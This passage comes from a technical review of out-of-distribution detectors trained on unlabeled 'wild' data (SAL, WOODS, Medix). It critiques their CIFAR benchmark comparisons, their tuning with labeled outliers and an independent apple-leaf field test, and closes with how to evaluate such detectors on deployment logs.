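| CIFAR-10 | The five usual collections (average) | 3.77% | 0.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 38.92% | 24.51% |
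| CIFAR-100 | The five usual collections (average) | 7.80% | 1.88% |
| CIFAR-100, first 50 classes | CIFAR-100, last 50 classes | 41.28% | 29.71% |

SAL still performs best, but it now accepts a quarter or more of the outliers. Some of the increase occurs because the task is truly harder, since CIFAR-100 includes buses and pickup trucks, which look much like the trucks in CIFAR-10. The results on this harder test are still the better guide for the orchard, where the most important outlier is a new disease that looks like a known one.

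### Tuning with known outliers

Katz-Samuels and colleagues set aside part of each outlier collection to choose the settings for WOODS. For Medix, Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025) tried four values each for the number of images removed per round and the stopping tolerance, and chose among them "with the objective of maximizing OOD performance" (*A Median Perspective on Unlabeled Data for Out-of-Distribution Detection*). Measuring that performance requires images labeled as OOD, which the learner isn't supposed to have.

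Labeling 1,000 randomly chosen wild images was enough to remove most of SCONE's detection errors on Textures. An operator who has enough known outliers to tune WOODS or Medix could use them for training instead, so a fair comparison would test these methods against one that trains on labeled outliers.

Tuning on the test images themselves would add a second advantage, because the best score would be partly due to luck. If all 16 combinations of Medix's settings had a true FPR95 of 6%, and chance shifted each measurement by about 1 point, the lowest of the 16 measurements would average about 4.2%. A separate validation set would remove this bias, but the Medix paper mentions none.

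Abbas and colleagues describe Medix as robust to its settings, based on three combinations tested with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and SVHN as the outliers. FPR95 was 0.16% at the chosen settings, 0.20% with a tighter tolerance and 0.68% when each round removed 10,000 images instead of 20,000. All three are low, but WOODS scored 0.17% on the same collection, so Medix about matched it at the chosen settings and had four times its error with the smaller batch. SVHN is also one of the easiest collections, so the same check on Places365 would be more informative.

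SAL depends less on this kind of tuning because its filtering threshold comes from ID data.

An operator could tune any of these detectors without labeled outliers by using the counting argument of Blanchard and colleagues:

1. Hold out some ID inputs and some wild inputs from training.
2. For each combination of settings, set the threshold to accept 95% of the held-out ID inputs.
3. Keep the combination that accepts the fewest held-out wild inputs.

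The weakness is again sampling noise. Du and colleagues report a 5.92-point gap in FPR95 between SAL and WOODS on CIFAR-100, which at π = 0.1 is a gap of only 0.59 points in wild acceptance. For that gap to be twice its standard error, the operator needs roughly 1,000 held-out wild images if the two detectors reject the same ID images, and roughly 11,000 if their ID mistakes are unrelated. This kind of tuning can rule out bad settings with fairly little data, but it needs a lot to choose between two good ones. It also goes wrong when known classes have changed in appearance, because it then favors the detector that rejects the changed images.

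SCONE and ERD already avoid labeled outliers for part of their tuning.

### Comparing figures across papers

In the main CIFAR-100 table for Medix, the rows for WOODS, outlier exposure and energy training are identical to the results Du and colleagues had already published for π = 0.5. Du and colleagues also report results for SAL, but Abbas and colleagues leave it out of every table in the Medix paper and don't explain why. The next table compares the three methods by FPR95, with averages calculated from the five individual results.

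| Method | SVHN | LSUN cropped | LSUN resized | Textures | Places365 | Average | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOODS | 0.17% | 0.48% | 1.24% | 9.95% | 21.87% | 6.74% | 73.91% |
| Medix | 0.16% | 0.13% | 0.83% | 8.02% | 15.99% | 5.03% | 73.33% |
| SAL | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 5.64% | 1.27% | 1.40% | 73.77% |

SAL has the lowest error on every collection, and its classification accuracy is slightly higher than that of Medix. The gap in average error would be wider with the printed Medix average of 5.42%. The paper's claim that Medix outperforms existing methods "across the board" therefore holds at most for the methods it was compared with, and one of those, WOODS, did better on Textures with ImageNet-1k.

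A difference in how the papers mix ID and OOD images might justify leaving SAL's results out of the comparison with Medix. Abbas and colleagues mix the images once for the whole dataset, whereas Du and colleagues fix the proportion in every batch. But the WOODS figures in that comparison also come from batches with a fixed proportion, so if the difference rules out SAL's results, it rules out those figures too. Comparing Medix and SAL directly would require running both filters on the same mixture.

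The ten ID-only rows also match those of Du and colleagues, so 13 of the 14 rows in the Medix table repeat earlier results. Papers that share a protocol often reuse results, which saves computing time, but a baseline that appears in three papers may come from only one set of runs.

Results for the same method can differ between papers by more than the gap between methods. Katz-Samuels and colleagues report an FPR95 of 1.57% for outlier exposure on SVHN at π = 0.1, while Du and colleagues report 2.59% at π = 0.2. More outliers should lower the error, so something else probably changed between the two experiments. The good methods all have an FPR95 below about 1% on SVHN and the two LSUN collections, so differences between papers on these datasets mean very little.

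Comparisons within one paper are more reliable, and in those SAL's lead over WOODS looks solid. Du and colleagues tested both methods at four more values of π, and SAL had the lower average error at all four. At π = 0.05 the averages were 2.79% for SAL and 9.33% for WOODS, and at π = 0.9 they were 1.75% and 3.64%. A small π hardly affected SAL on Textures, but on Places365 its FPR95 rose from 1.27% at π = 0.5 to 6.21% at π = 0.05.

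Results also depend on the network, especially for methods that use only ID data. DICE, which scores inputs after removing the less important weights, had an average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 of 49.9% with ResNet-18, 70.7% with Wide ResNet-40-2 and 83.5% with ResNet-34. WOODS is affected too. When Abbas and colleagues ran it themselves with ResNet-50, it accepted more than twice the share of Places365 images reported in their main table.

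On ResNet-34, Medix averaged 8.68% over four collections, while DRL, the best of the recent ID-only methods compared with it, averaged 36.43%. Only Medix had trained on outliers from the test collections, so the gap mostly measures the value of the wild data and is weak evidence about the median filter. SAL averaged 2.0% on the same four collections and type of network with π at only 0.1, although the training schedules differed.

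The benchmark is unfair to the wild-data methods in one respect. They train on half as many labels as most ID-only methods, because the other half of the CIFAR training set supplies the unlabeled ID images. An operator would keep every label and get the unlabeled images from deployment. The loss of classification accuracy in these tables, 2.6 points for Medix on CIFAR-100, may therefore be larger than an operator would see.

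### An outside test on apple leaves

Shah, an independent researcher, tested WOODS on a task chosen to be closer to real use, with a dataset of 15,675 photographs of apple leaves taken in natural field conditions. The network was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Leaf photographs made up about half of the wild data and 1,600 ImageNet-O images made up the rest, so π was about 0.5. The test outliers were 8,041 images of cars, 5,640 of textures and 8,189 of flowers. None of these appeared in training, so the test is non-stationary.

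The table gives FPR95 for all seven detectors, in order of their average AUROC.

| Method | ImageNet-O images in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth class for outliers | labeled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.000 |
| Energy training | labeled | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% | 0.944 |
| Outlier exposure | labeled | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% | 0.877 |
| WOODS | unlabeled | 85.8% | 59.7% | 84.7% | 0.804 |
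| Five yes/no outputs | none | 90.4% | 66.0% | 74.5% | 0.796 |
| Energy score | none | 99.5% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 0.566 |
| Softmax confidence | none | 100.0% | 94.2% | 100.0% | 0.557 |

WOODS ranked fourth of seven methods, last among the four that trained on outliers, and had the lowest classification accuracy. Its lead over the five yes/no outputs is too small to mean much without repeated runs. Its average FPR95 of 77% is worse than the 54% it reached on CIFAR-100 with mismatched outliers.

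The missing labels explain only part of WOODS's shortfall. Outlier exposure had those labels and still accepted as many flowers as WOODS did. Adding a sixth class for outliers nearly eliminated errors using the same 1,600 images, so those images contained enough information to separate leaves from everything else in the test. Shah treats the sixth-class result as an upper bound because the method assumes known outliers from the start. But the sixth-class model also began from the ImageNet weights, whereas the other methods that used outliers fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier. Some of WOODS's shortfall may come from starting with that classifier, or from the training instability that Shah had to control.

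A simpler score that used no outliers did better than WOODS on flowers. Shah used the original leaf classifier's internal features to measure each image's distance from its five nearest training images. This gave an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.762 for WOODS.

The paper gives two different AUROCs for softmax confidence on flowers, 0.415 in its main table and 0.58 in the text. They add up to almost exactly 1, as they would if one calculation had reversed the direction of the score. The finding that the leaf classifier did worse than chance on flowers is therefore doubtful, but it performed poorly by either figure, since 0.58 is also close to chance.

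Shah thinks deployed systems probably collect a higher share of OOD inputs than this mixture had, and so expects WOODS to improve in practice. That would mean most deployed inputs are OOD. Du and colleagues use π = 0.1 because they expect most inputs to remain ID. If they are right, the leaf test gave WOODS a higher share of OOD inputs than it would get in an orchard.

### From simulated mixtures to deployment logs

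Katz-Samuels and colleagues, Du and colleagues, Abbas and colleagues and Shah all built their wild data from existing image collections. Random draws guarantee that the ID part of the mixture follows the training distribution and that the inputs are independent, but a deployed system guarantees neither. Even the leaf test has this limit, because Shah split the photographs at random, so the wild leaves come from the same pool as the training leaves and don't reflect a new season or a failing camera. Shah also considered testing SCONE, but the classifier's training already included strong blur and color changes, and anything stronger made the leaves unrecognizable.

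Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that real mixtures may be "noisy, corrupted, or inconsistently sampled". Their ImageNet-1k experiment shows that WOODS and Medix can both handle 1,000 classes and full-size photographs. It is also a useful outside check on WOODS, since they ran its public code. But the experiment covers only two outlier collections, and it again uses the same kind of outlier in training and testing.

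A stricter test would be to train the detector on the earlier inputs in a deployed classifier's log and measure its errors on the later ones. The main difficulty is labeling. If π is 0.01, finding 400 outliers means checking about 40,000 random inputs, and that would be enough to estimate an FPR95 near 10% to within about 3 percentage points.

Checking only the inputs that the detector rejects takes much less work, but it misses the outliers that the detector accepted, which are hard to find by sampling. If a detector rejects 5% of ID inputs and catches 90% of outliers, then of 10,000 inputs at π = 0.01 it accepts 9,405 ID inputs and 10 outliers. A random sample of 1,000 accepted inputs would contain about one outlier.
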